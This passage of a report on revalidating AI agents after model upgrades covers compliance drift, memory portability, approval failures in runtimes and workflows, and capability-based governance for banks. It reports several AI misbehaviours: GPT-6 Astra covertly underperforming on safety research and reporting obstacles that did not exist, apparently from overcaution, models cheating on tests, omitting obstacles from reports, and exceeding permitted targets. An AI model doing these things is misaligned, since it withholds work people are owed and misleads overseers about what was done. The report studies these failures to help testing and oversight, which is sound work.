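|---|---|---|
| Gemma and GLM | 3.3 | 0.7 to 6.2 |
| Gemma and DeepSeek | 2.5 | 0.1 to 5.3 |
| DeepSeek and GLM | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.5 |

Moving from Gemma to GLM would more than double the share of runs with violations, from 2.9% to 6.2%.

The persona and memory cut Gemma's violations by about two thirds, moving it from last to first among the three models, but had no measurable effect on the other two. A bank that compared the models without its own instructions would therefore have rejected the one that worked best with them. A bank already running Gemma might have good evidence that its persona prevents violations, but that evidence would no longer apply after a switch to GLM. The anchoring note did not measurably change compliance on any model, so an owner can't rely on telling the new model to behave like the old one.

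All three models scored 4 or 5 for stated commitment in every run, with or without the persona, so an owner who checked the new model by asking whether it would follow policy would have passed any of them. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a more specific question, such as asking the agent to recall the rule for a scenario, might have separated the models. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) reports a similar difference between what models said they would do and what they did, over 2,031 sessions with eight models. Compliance with instructions about how to do the work ranged from 0% on file tasks to 97% on audit tasks. The paper recommends that organisations in regulated fields log tool calls by default.

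### How firm the differences are

The study did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if the models were all equally compliant, three comparisons at the 5% level could produce at least one false positive up to 14% of the time. After a rough correction based on the published intervals, the gap between Gemma and GLM is borderline significant, and the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek is no longer significant. Gemma's response to the persona remains clearly significant, which makes it the best-supported result in the study.

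The conclusion that DeepSeek and GLM preserve the agent's behaviour needs just as much caution. The interval for that pair reaches 3.5 points, so the experiment could not rule out a difference as large as the one between Gemma and GLM. The two models may also fail on different cases, and could then disagree on up to nearly 12% of runs. The drift statistic in *RADE* would show whether they do.

The compliance rates exclude 80 runs in which the judge could not tell what the agent had decided. GLM accounted for 60 of them, 13 to 20 in each condition. In real use, an agent that gives no clear decision hasn't done its job. If those runs counted as failures, GLM's baseline compliance rate would drop to about 90% or 91%, and GLM and DeepSeek might no longer look alike.

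Using one judge throughout keeps the scoring constant, but the judge may misread one model's style more often than another's. The study does not check the judge against human readers, and an error rate one or two points higher for one model would explain much of a three-point gap. However, the judge was given the list of compliant options and mainly had to identify which one the agent had picked, which is far easier than grading free text.

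The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation. An agent that chooses "escalate to a supervisor" from a list has only said what it would do, and it might then never call the escalation tool. Cao and colleagues found this kind of failure in GPT-5. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the format may hide differences in procedure. The three models also come from different families, so the results apply more directly to a change of supplier than to a supplier's routine upgrade.

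### How many runs a comparison needs

A bank might want to know whether an upgrade has lowered compliance from 97% to 94%, roughly the gap between Gemma and GLM. The standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.97 and 0.94, n comes to about 750. Kang and colleagues had 480 runs per model in each condition, which would detect such a fall only about 60% of the time, even if every run were independent.

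Repeats of one scenario are not independent. If an agent misunderstands the rule on gifts from clients, it will probably fail the gift scenario all five times, and the four extra failures add little to what the first one showed. Statisticians adjust for this with

effective runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike those runs are. It is 0 if repeats resemble each other no more than runs of different scenarios do, and 1 if they always give the same result. At a ρ of 0.5, 480 runs, five per scenario, give as much information as 160 independent runs. To match 750 independent runs, the bank would need 2,250 runs, five for each of 450 scenarios.

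Kang and colleagues' published intervals are slightly wider than 480 independent runs would give, so the researchers seem to have made some allowance for repeated runs. But their 96 cases are eight versions each of 12 scenarios, and a model that misreads the rule in one domain may fail several versions of the same scenario. The real uncertainty could therefore be larger than the intervals show.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats each question as one unit, however many paraphrases of it the model answers. Two batteries of 30 questions, each question paraphrased six ways, test whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs and whether it accepts being stopped. Before comparing versions, Kaplan compares each model with itself. In 40 such tests of resource seeking, two samples from the same model typically differed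 by about three points.

Kaplan also gives the smallest drift that each comparison could detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For a model that gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, 30 questions were enough to detect a shift of about three points. For a model that did so 63% of the time, the smallest detectable shift was between 8 and 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness.

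Thirty questions can be enough partly because both versions answer the same ones, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The bank can do the same and may then need fewer than 750 runs, though it still needs a good range of scenarios. It should also keep testing the old version, or at least store its full results, because a paired comparison isn't possible with only an average.

Some failures are too serious to judge by comparing rates. If the agent makes no forbidden payments in 750 independent runs, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/750, or 0.4%. An agent that handles 10,000 cases a month could still make up to 40 forbidden payments in that time, so a software check on payments is more useful than another thousand test runs. Gathering enough scenarios also takes time, which is one reason for proposals to suspend an agent's authority after a version change.

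### Regressions behind a higher average

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for an easier way to find the cases that an upgrade breaks. They studied six updates to small open-weight models, all of which raised average accuracy. A case is a "negative flip" if the old version got it right and the new version got it wrong. On one set of programming problems, the old versions each solved between 121 and 296, and five of the six updates each caused between 17 and 40 negative flips.

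The researchers tested whether they could predict these flips from signals such as the new model's confidence or the difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to the same answer. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing probabilities helped more often on code and harder mathematics, but no signal was best for every task or update.

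Even the successful signals are much less useful in practice, because a bank won't normally know which questions the old version answered correctly. On one multiple-choice benchmark, confidence ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time when the analysis was limited to those questions. Without that restriction, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Only one of the three examples they discuss showed a clear net gain of 1.8 points, because going back also undoes the new version's improvements. Most of the signals need access to a model's internal calculations, which suppliers of rented models don't provide. For now, a bank has to run its own cases on the new version to learn which ones it breaks.

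For an agent, a change of format can be a regression. In the small trial by Chishti and colleagues, code for databases and logins stayed largely stable across Claude versions, while tasks that required structured data varied more. One version wrapped its output in extra information, another wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some added explanations despite an instruction to return only code. A person can easily ignore an added explanation, but a payment system that accepts only a bare record may reject the whole reply. Three to five runs per prompt are enough to expose a format that always breaks, but passing them is weak evidence of safety, because a version that fails one time in ten still passes three runs in a row 73% of the time.

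The tests also have to use the reasoning setting the agent will run with. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a copy trained only on good advice. When the models reasoned before answering, their results on the questions about seeking resources were indistinguishable. With reasoning switched off, the model with the harmful training gave the desired answer 30 points less often. This deliberate training is much cruder than a normal update. But an owner who validates an agent with reasoning on and later turns it down to save money, much as Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, could expose drift that was already there during validation.

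### A dated model version that may have changed

An owner can schedule these tests when the supplier announces an upgrade, but gets no warning of a silent update. In that case, even good evidence that the agent's behaviour has changed may not show that the model was the cause.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a large change in OpenAI's GPT-4o under a name that includes a fixed date. An agent tried different styles of answer and moved towards those GPT-4o preferred. Liu measured how strongly preferences from one type of task carried over to another, on a scale where zero means no effect and anything above 0.5 is substantial. Eight runs in May 2026 averaged 1.18, but eight runs of the same procedure in June all gave exactly zero. Liu concluded that a silent update was the only plausible explanation.

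The zero result has other possible explanations. The experiment reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could have sent the requests to a different model or failed to return usable verdicts. The procedure is partly random, so a result of exactly zero in eight runs looks more like a fault of that kind than a change in how the model judges. If no verdicts arrive, the agent never updates its preferences, and the measure has to be zero. On 27 June, Liu ran the experiment through a different service, five times with each of two update rules. The strong effect returned, with averages of 1.25 and 1.01, which a permanent update to GPT-4o would not explain.

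The May and June results differ by far more than chance would explain, so something changed. Hourly probes by Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, which is another reason to suspect the reseller, although the probes covered an earlier period. A bank in Liu's position would want to record the reseller as well as the model in its inventory, and to keep the judge's raw replies in its traces. If those replies had been empty in June, the bank could have found the fault in minutes.

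Kaplan cites a more ordinary case, in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The name has no date, so the result is a good argument for using dated versions, but it doesn't show that dated versions change.

### Notes that the old model wrote

Kang and colleagues wrote their agents' memory themselves and gave every model the same text. In practice, an agent often writes its own notes, and after an upgrade the new model has to work from what the old one recorded. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested this with two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Goyal and Ray created 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions whose answers were random codes, so the models could not know the answers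 from training. Each model wrote notes on the histories, then answered questions using its own notes and the other model's.

| Model answering | Accuracy from its own notes | Accuracy from the other model's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |

The effect of swapping notes is close to zero when averaged over both directions, but that average doesn't help an owner, who upgrades in only one. When an owner moves from Llama to Qwen, the agent's score falls from 37.6%, with Llama reading its own notes, to 33.9%, with Qwen reading Llama's notes. Qwen does much better than Llama when each works from its own notes, so an owner who had tested the two models with fresh memories would have expected the upgrade to improve the agent.

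Most of the loss happened when the model wrote the notes. In an early check, Qwen's notes kept 86% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, while Llama's kept 65%. The refund agent could have the same problem if its old model recorded "customer had a refund in March" and left out the order number. No later model can recover the number from that note, and the agent may refund the same order again.

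Repairing the notes therefore depends on whether the owner has kept the original history. When Goyal and Ray had a model rewrite the notes without it, none of the 48 cases got back to 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history, Qwen got there in 34 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it hit its output length limit every time. Keeping full customer histories also creates privacy risks, so an owner has to decide how long to keep them and who may read them.

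A fixed format was much more robust. When both models filled in records with set fields, such as a project and its deadline, swapping the model that wrote them changed accuracy by at most about a tenth of a point. The researchers designed the fields around the artificial histories, so a real business would probably have more information that doesn't fit them. But for an order number, a refund amount and a date, a fixed record seems clearly better than a sentence.

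The search system needs its own test. Many agents find old records by converting text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and looking for similar ones. Replacing the embedding model and reconverting every record raised accuracy by 11.9 points. With only half the records reconverted, the gain was 5.0 points, because embeddings from the two models are not comparable. The mismatch caused no crash or error message, since both models produce lists of the same length.

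### Work that only looks complete

A new model with the right information may still do less of the work than it reports. On 4 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without telling the researchers. According to passages from the disclosure quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

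OpenAI tested Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on pairs of coding tasks. The two tasks in a pair had the same technical content, but the names, comments and documentation presented one as safety research and the other as research on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. Sol showed essentially no gap. A laboratory that replaced Sol with Astra would therefore have introduced this gap even if it kept the same prompt and tools.

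OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found its exact cause. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The gap nearly disappeared when OpenAI excluded every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI therefore considers excessive caution the simplest explanation, and it found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research.

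A quiet failure does the same practical harm whatever the motive. It can lead a researcher to conclude that an idea doesn't work, whereas after an open refusal, the researcher would know to find another tool. IT之家 reports that one project made no progress for days until the researcher switched models. In a bank, an agent could search half the files and report that it found no sign of fraud, and the bank might then close the case.

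OpenAI's paired tasks would be easy to adapt. A validator could give the agent a set of accounts containing ten errors twice, once as a routine reconciliation and once as an investigation of a senior employee. If the agent finds nine errors in the reconciliation but only five in the investigation, and the pattern holds over many sets of accounts, then its "nothing further found" is less reliable in investigations than in reconciliations.

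The upgrade from Sol to Astra also brought an improvement. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Without OpenAI's production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. These two tests of whether an agent stays within its authority gave opposite results, so neither can replace testing the limits that matter in a particular job.

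OpenAI found a similar trade-off in the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and decided not to release it. The model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits and reporting what it had done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. A bank that judged the new version only by completed tasks would have missed both problems.

Public comparisons of models can help an owner choose what to test. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published data on how often models cheat, meaning they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rates over 25 scenarios were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8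 Flash. Detecting differences this large doesn't take 750 runs, and an agent moved from one end of the list to the other would need new checks on its finished work.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 11% and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A low cheating rate doesn't guarantee that a model reports its work honestly. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, according to the company's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

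Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. An owner who relies on such an instruction should retest it after every change of model, since the persona that worked well on Gemma made no measurable difference to DeepSeek or GLM.

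## Approvals that do not control the action: tests of models, runtimes and workflows

An owner who doesn't want to rely on instructions can make the agent ask a person before each consequential action. But the person's answer is only a message until software acts on it, and no software acted on Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens after the person approves or rejects an action. They tested the models that choose an agent's actions, the runtimes that pause and resume those actions, and the workflows that connect a decision to its result. Most of the failures they found were approved jobs that were never finished, but some rejected or withdrawn actions went ahead.

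### What a decision requires of the agent

Deng and colleagues separate two requirements. Refusal safety means that no rejected action takes effect after the decision, even if something reverses it later. Authorisation completeness means that the agent finishes every approved action within a set number of turns, provided the approval still stands, the action is still possible and any conditions still hold. The approved actions still outstanding are

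P(τ) = A_latest \ done(τ)

where τ is the trajectory so far, A_latest is the set of actions that the latest decision approves, and done(τ) is the set that the business records show as complete. The backslash means "except for".

Suppose an agent offers to cancel a customer's orders for a lamp (action A) and a desk (action B). The customer approves A and rejects B, so P contains only A. Once the shop's records show that the lamp order is cancelled, P is empty. If the agent cancels neither order, it satisfies refusal safety but has not done what the customer approved, so A stays in P. If it cancels both, P is empty even though the customer refused B, so the shop also needs a list of rejected actions. If the customer decides to keep the lamp before the agent acts, that decision removes A from P.

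Measuring only one requirement can be badly misleading. Deng and colleagues included an agent that never acts, which avoided all 100 denied actions but completed none of the 100 approved cases. An agent that always acts completed every approved case but also took every denied action. A bank that reports only how many forbidden payments it prevented could therefore consider an agent safe when it is failing to make any payments at all.

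### Models that ask again

The tests of models used a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Deng and colleagues wrote 100 cases and ran each twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They checked the shop's records instead of having another model grade the conversation. When an approved action was missing, they carried it out on a copy of the records to confirm it had been possible. They then ran each approved case five more times.

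| Model | Approved cases completed | Denied actions carried out | Approved cases completed in the repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 474 of 500 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 494 of 500 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 490 of 500 |

In the paired runs, the models completed 293 of 300 approved cases and carried out no denied action. In five of the seven failures, the model asked for approval the customer had already given. For example, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the customer had also approved. In the other two failures, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order, and Haiku lost track of an exchange the customer had approved earlier in the conversation.

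One of the five repeated questions was defensible, because GPT-6.1-Sol was disclosing a price difference that might have made the customer reconsider. Deng and colleagues count that case as unfinished but distinguish it from a plain omission. A validator should do the same, since an agent trained never to ask twice might also stop asking when the price changes.

The 2.3% failure rate doesn't predict how often approvals fail in ordinary use. Deng and colleagues chose cases in which they expected trouble, such as batches with mixed decisions and approvals that the agent could act on only later, and the failures clustered in those cases. The repeat runs add little variety because they use the same 100 cases, but they show that DeepSeek's perfect first score was partly luck. Even if a model carried out no denied actions in 100 cases, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as 3.7%.

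The models also obeyed refusals under pressure. Deng and colleagues added urgency, an earlier broad consent, a persistent business goal or other useful work that the agent could continue. In 72 runs where the action was rejected, the models never carried it out, and they completed the related work they were allowed to do. By contrast, agents in Kang and colleagues' experiments sometimes broke workplace rules. An explicit refusal of one named action may be easier to follow than a general rule, but the pressure tests used only six starting points.

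### Wording the approval differently

Deng and colleagues also tried four changes to the prompt on 30 randomly chosen cases, with five runs per case. When the prompt restated exactly which action the customer had approved, GPT-6.1-Sol's completions rose from 142 to 150 of 150. A running list of approvals and completed actions also gave 150. An action card generated by the system gave 144, and a more affirmative wording that didn't restate the action gave 138, slightly fewer than the original prompt.

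These comparisons are exploratory. The eight extra completions came from only three cases, which went from some failures to none while no case got worse. If the restatement made no difference, three changed cases would all go the same way with probability

p = 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

The researchers would have needed six such cases, and none in the opposite direction, to bring p below 0.05. The restatement improved Haiku's results on two cases and worsened them on three. In a separate test of GPT-6.1-Sol on 20 selected cases, completions rose from 96 to 100 of 100, but again the whole gain came from three cases.

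A firm could reasonably try restating the approved action, since this takes little effort. It should test the wording on its own cases, and again whenever the model changes.

### Runtimes that lose an approved action

After the model generates a correct call, the runtime still has to hold it while a person decides, match the answer to the call and then carry it out. To test these steps alone, Deng and colleagues kept the calls, decisions and business records the same and varied how the runtime received the answers.

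One test ran Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) on three tasks, each with two cancellations that needed approval. ADK carried out both cancellations when the approvals arrived in separate replies, whether one after another or at the same time. When one combined reply approved both, ADK carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, even though the trace contained two requests and two approvals each time. ADK handled a combined reply that approved one cancellation and rejected the other without losing the approved cancellation, so a tester who tried only mixed decisions would have missed the fault.

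Three tasks are a small sample, but a loss in every combined approval and in none of the others is too regular to be chance. ADK's documentation labels the confirmation feature experimental and tells developers to include in each reply the identifier of the request it answers. These identifiers give a correct runtime the information it needs to keep two approvals separate. The models don't seem to be the cause, since their saved proposals completed every valid control run in two other runtimes, OpenAI's Agents SDK and LangGraph.

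CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, lost far more approvals. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* explains that when a flow pauses for a person, CrewAI automatically saves the flow's state, and the application later restores the flow and passes in the person's answer. Suppose a refund has to wait for both a warehouse check and a manager's approval. The warehouse check finishes, the flow pauses, and the manager approves an hour later. In the failing runs, CrewAI still had the approval, the business records and the finished check, but it had lost the information that the refund was waiting for both, so it never resumed the refund.

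CrewAI failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions, though it blocked all 672 rejected ones. After Deng and colleagues repaired a copy of its code, that copy carried out all 672 approved actions. The repair changed two parts of the scheduling at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

A CrewAI user should not expect half of all approvals to fail. The runs came from 42 source tasks, each repeated under many combinations of conditions, and a fault that always occurred in eight of the sixteen approved combinations for every task would produce the total of 336. A flow could lose anywhere from none to all of its approvals, depending on how often it pauses at the affected points. An owner therefore learns more by testing each kind of pause once than by testing the most common kind repeatedly.

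CrewAI's documentation also describes letting a person reply in free text, which a language model then sorts into an outcome such as "approved" or "needs revision". The developer can set a default outcome for people who press Enter without typing. The documentation recommends a safe default, but one of its examples uses approval. The inventory should list the sorting model and the default, because a change to either could turn a doubtful reply into permission to act.

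### Approvals that become outdated

A runtime can also carry out an action after its approval is no longer valid. Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated banking tools in Agno, a toolkit in which developers mark the tools that need confirmation. According to Agno's *User Confirmation*, when the agent is about to call one of these tools, the run pauses until the application confirms or rejects each waiting call.

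In one set of tests, a customer approved a transfer only if a reserve would remain in the account. With invented amounts, it went like this:

1. The agent proposes to transfer $2,000 from an account with $5,000, and Agno pauses the run.
2. The customer approves, on condition that at least $2,500 stays in the account.
3. Before the run continues, another authorised payment of $1,000 settles, which leaves $4,000.
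4. The run continues, and Agno carries out the transfer it was holding. The account now has $2,000, which is $500 below the reserve.

With each of the three models, the transfer went through in all four runs where the customer had approved it and the other payment settled first. In two of GPT-6.1-Sol's runs, the model's provider then returned an error. An owner who assumed that a failed run had moved no money would have been wrong, and might have paid again.

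In the next set, the customer approved a transfer, then sent a new message withdrawing it and approving a different one. Agno carried out the waiting transfer before the model processed the message, again in four of four runs with every model. In some runs the agent also never made the replacement transfer, so a customer could be left with only the payment they had cancelled. This happened in 2 of GPT-6.1-Sol's 16 runs and 8 of DeepSeek's, but in none of Haiku's.

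A likely remedy is for the application to reject the waiting call when the customer changes their mind, before continuing the run. Agno's documentation says an application can do this and attach a note with the reason. The old transfer should then never start. Changing the model would not help, because the call was already waiting when the customer changed their mind.

The last set of tests covered delegation. The main agent handed the remaining approved work to a specialist agent, which also had to respect an earlier rejection. GPT-6.1-Sol omitted approved work in none of its 16 runs, DeepSeek in one of 16 and Haiku in seven of 16. These figures don't rank the models fairly, because Deng and colleagues replayed a saved proposal for DeepSeek and removed a conflicting instruction for Haiku to get them to the point of approval. The omissions are still a good reason to check that a hand-off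 includes the person's decisions as well as the task.

An approval can become outdated without anyone changing their mind. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily budget credits. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit. Software checks both requests against the 9 credits already spent and allows both, so the total reaches 11. In a test with 256 competing transfers and a budget that allowed only 50, a common policy engine that checked only at the time of the request let about 81 through.

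In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that software should decide on permission at each tool call instead of granting broad access when the agent starts. Agno pauses at each marked call, but the problem in the banking tests arose between the approval and the transfer, so the software has to check the conditions again just before the money moves.

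Such a check prevents the bad transfer, but it can also leave an approved transfer without the money it needs. In tests by Peng and Wu, one transfer waited for a person's approval while another tried to spend the same budget. With only a second check, the competing transfer spent the money first and the approved one failed. When the software instead reserved the money as it asked for approval, it refused the competing transfer at once and the approved one went through. Sixteen unrelated transfers also finished without waiting for the approval. Reservations were slower than a second check when many teams competed. All of these tests used scripts instead of language models.

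With the customer's $2,500 reserve, the bank would have to either delay the $1,000 payment or let it through and forgo the approved transfer. The bank should make this business decision before the agent goes into service.

Some changes don't affect an approval at all. If an auditor adds a note to an account, the record changes, but a transfer from it is as safe as before. If the bank freezes the account, the transfer must stop. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared checks on pairs of harmless and harmful changes like these:

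| Check just before the action | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | Stops nearly all work in a busy system |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | Can't distinguish a note from a freeze |
| Do the stated safety conditions still hold? | 0% | Missed all five hazards outside those conditions |

None of the three checks let through a harmful change that the stated conditions covered. The 80% figure depends on how many of the harmless test changes touched the record, so it isn't an estimate for a real bank. Checking the conditions is the most useful of the three if the bank has listed them well. For a large, rare payment, the bank might reasonably add the check for any change to the record and accept some unnecessary requests for a new approval.

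Zheng and colleagues also found that changing the model can weaken a check that looks like ordinary software. In one design, the model outputs the version number of the record it read, and the software compares that number with the current version. Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly, and harmful changes got past the check in at most 1.1% of decisions. Phi-4-mini gave a different number in 44% of its proposals. Sometimes that number matched the new version, and harmful changes got through in about 15% of decisions. When the runtime, rather than the model, kept the version number, no harmful changes got through.

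### Workflows that carry on after a rejection

A workflow can carry out a rejected action even when the model and runtime work correctly. n8n is a tool for building workflows by connecting steps in a diagram. Its built-in approval feature, described in *Human-in-the-loop for tools*, doesn't run a denied action. But builders can also add a step that waits for a reply and connect the later steps themselves. This kind of workflow continues after any reply, so the builder has to add another step that checks whether the reply was yes or no.

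Deng and colleagues replayed public n8n workflows with fixed content and intercepted the messages to outside services. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, 55 stopped the protected action after a rejection and four carried it out. One sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, and a third published a social media post, all without checking the decision. The fourth followed its rejection route but wrote "Approved" in the status field, which was fixed by changing the word to "Pending".

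All four workflows would have passed an inspection that checked only for an approval step, but testing each with a single rejection would have exposed the fault. The "Approved" entry is particularly risky for an organisation that relies on the status field as the record of the outcome, because a later system could act on a request that a person had refused.

The four failures amount to 6.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 16%. That interval assumes a random sample, but Deng and colleagues started with 5,606 public workflows and selected 100 whose approval steps they could interpret. They then dropped 33 that did not run to the end, two in which the action did not run even after approval, and six that were not comparable. A bank's own workflows may have been tested more than these public examples, or they may have been copied from an example with the same mistake.

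### Finding the layer at fault

A customer whose order is still active after its cancellation was approved can't tell whether the model failed to act on the approval or the runtime lost it. Deng and colleagues look for the cause by comparing four records in order: the person's decision, the call the model generated, the call the runtime sent, and the final effect in the business records. The first mismatch shows where to start looking.

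| Failure | Decision | Generated call | Dispatch | Final effect | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol asks again about the second order | Approve both | First cancellation only | First only | One order still active | Model |
| ADK receives a combined reply | Approve both | Both cancellations | One only | One order still active | Runtime |
| Agno continues after the balance falls | Approve if the reserve remains | Transfer, valid when proposed | Sent after the condition failed | Reserve breached | Runtime |
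| n8n post goes out after a rejection | Reject | Fixed for the test | Post sent anyway | Post published | Workflow |

The first two failures look identical to the customer but need different fixes. Restating the approval in the prompt might help GPT-6.1-Sol, but it could not help ADK, where the model had already generated both calls.

A missing call doesn't prove that the model was at fault. In Claude Code's caching fault, the runtime had removed the model's earlier reasoning, and the model then seemed forgetful. The trace should therefore include the exact text that the model received, so that an investigator can see whether the approval was in it. The record of the decision also needs more than a name and a time. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry that "Alice approved" does not identify what Alice approved or under which policy.

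Deng and colleagues tested their method on 140 artificial traces, 120 with a planted fault and 20 without, and it labelled every one correctly. This shows that the rules work on the faults they describe. Real failures can have several causes, so the owner should run the case again after repairing the first disagreement.

The final effect should be checked separately even when the first three records agree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe an agent with approval to mark an invoice as paid. The database makes that change and reports success, but an automatic rule also creates a notification that nobody approved. Their system holds the changes before they become permanent, compares them with the approved result and undoes them if they differ. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct run and caught the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task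 and planted fault.

A database can hold a change back in this way, but an outside payment service usually can't. If the service receives a payment request but its reply gets lost, the payment may or may not have gone through. Zhang and colleagues classify this outcome as indeterminate and stop the work that depends on it. Someone then has to check with the payment service before the agent tries again, because a second request could pay the invoice twice.

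## A proposal to validate capabilities, worked through on a credit memo

Deng and colleagues found these faults by testing finished workflows one at a time, which takes too long when a bank has many. At the American bank BNY, 20,000 employees are building agents on one internal platform, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a bank validate the parts its agents share, called capabilities, and then check how each agent combines them.

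They reject two simpler approaches. If a bank validates every use from scratch, two departments may test the same document search to different standards, and both pay for the work. If it validates each tool instead, it has to start again whenever it replaces one, and it learns little about how context affects risk. An email tool carries less risk when it sends reminders to staff than when it sends loan offers to customers.

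### What a capability contains

A capability is a bounded class of actions whose authority, constraints and evidence are written down in advance. The authority is which tools and data the agent may use, and to what extent. The constraints include required approvals, forbidden sequences and time limits. The evidence is what the bank needs to validate and monitor the capability, such as test results, thresholds and records of each use. For a capability that retrieves company accounts, the authority might be read-only access to three approved sources, the constraint a limit on the age of the accounts, and the evidence a set of test requests with known answers.

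An agent's workflow chains capabilities together. Szpruch and colleagues describe it as a transition system:

W = (s₀, S, Π, δ)

S is the set of states the work can be in, starting from s₀. Each state records only what matters for control, such as how sensitive the data is and whether anyone has approved the result. Π is the set of actions, and δ gives the next state for each permitted pair of state and action, so s_(t+1) = δ(s_t, a_t). If δ has no entry for an action in the current state, the agent can't take that action. The language model still reads and writes within a capability, but δ determines which actions are allowed next.

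At each step the runtime applies a fixed rule to five attributes of the state. Alignment, from 0 to 1, is how well the task matches verified knowledge. Confidence, also from 0 to 1, is the strength of the evidence for the current result. The other three are whether the result has independent verification, whether new and unverified information has come in, and how many steps the run has taken. The rule works through these conditions in order:

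1. If the run has reached its maximum length, stop.
2. If alignment is below its threshold, retrieve more information.
3. If the result has no independent verification, verify it.
4. If confidence is below the escalation threshold, pass the case to a person.
5. If the result is verified and the run is within its length limit, continue.
6. If new information has passed verification, the agent may store it.
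7. Otherwise, stop or move to a fallback state.

A bank would have to tighten this list before programming it. The proposal also sets a separate threshold for accepting a result, but the list never uses it. If the bank escalates below 0.6 and accepts from 0.8, a result at 0.7 gets past the fourth condition and continues under the fifth. The sixth condition can never apply, because any run that gets past the first four satisfies the fifth.

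A run can end in three ways. It halts when it has produced a verified result, escalates when it has a result it can't confirm, and abstains when it runs out of steps without a result. The bank should count escalations and abstentions separately, because an escalation leaves a person with a candidate answer to examine, while an abstention needs a fuller investigation.

Many of the controls applied to agents while they run come from *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework by model-risk staff at Barclays. Szpruch and colleagues mainly add a way to reuse the evidence.

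### Tiers and inherited approval

The bank first assigns each use to a tier, based on five dimensions:

- Agency is how freely the agent plans and adapts over several steps.
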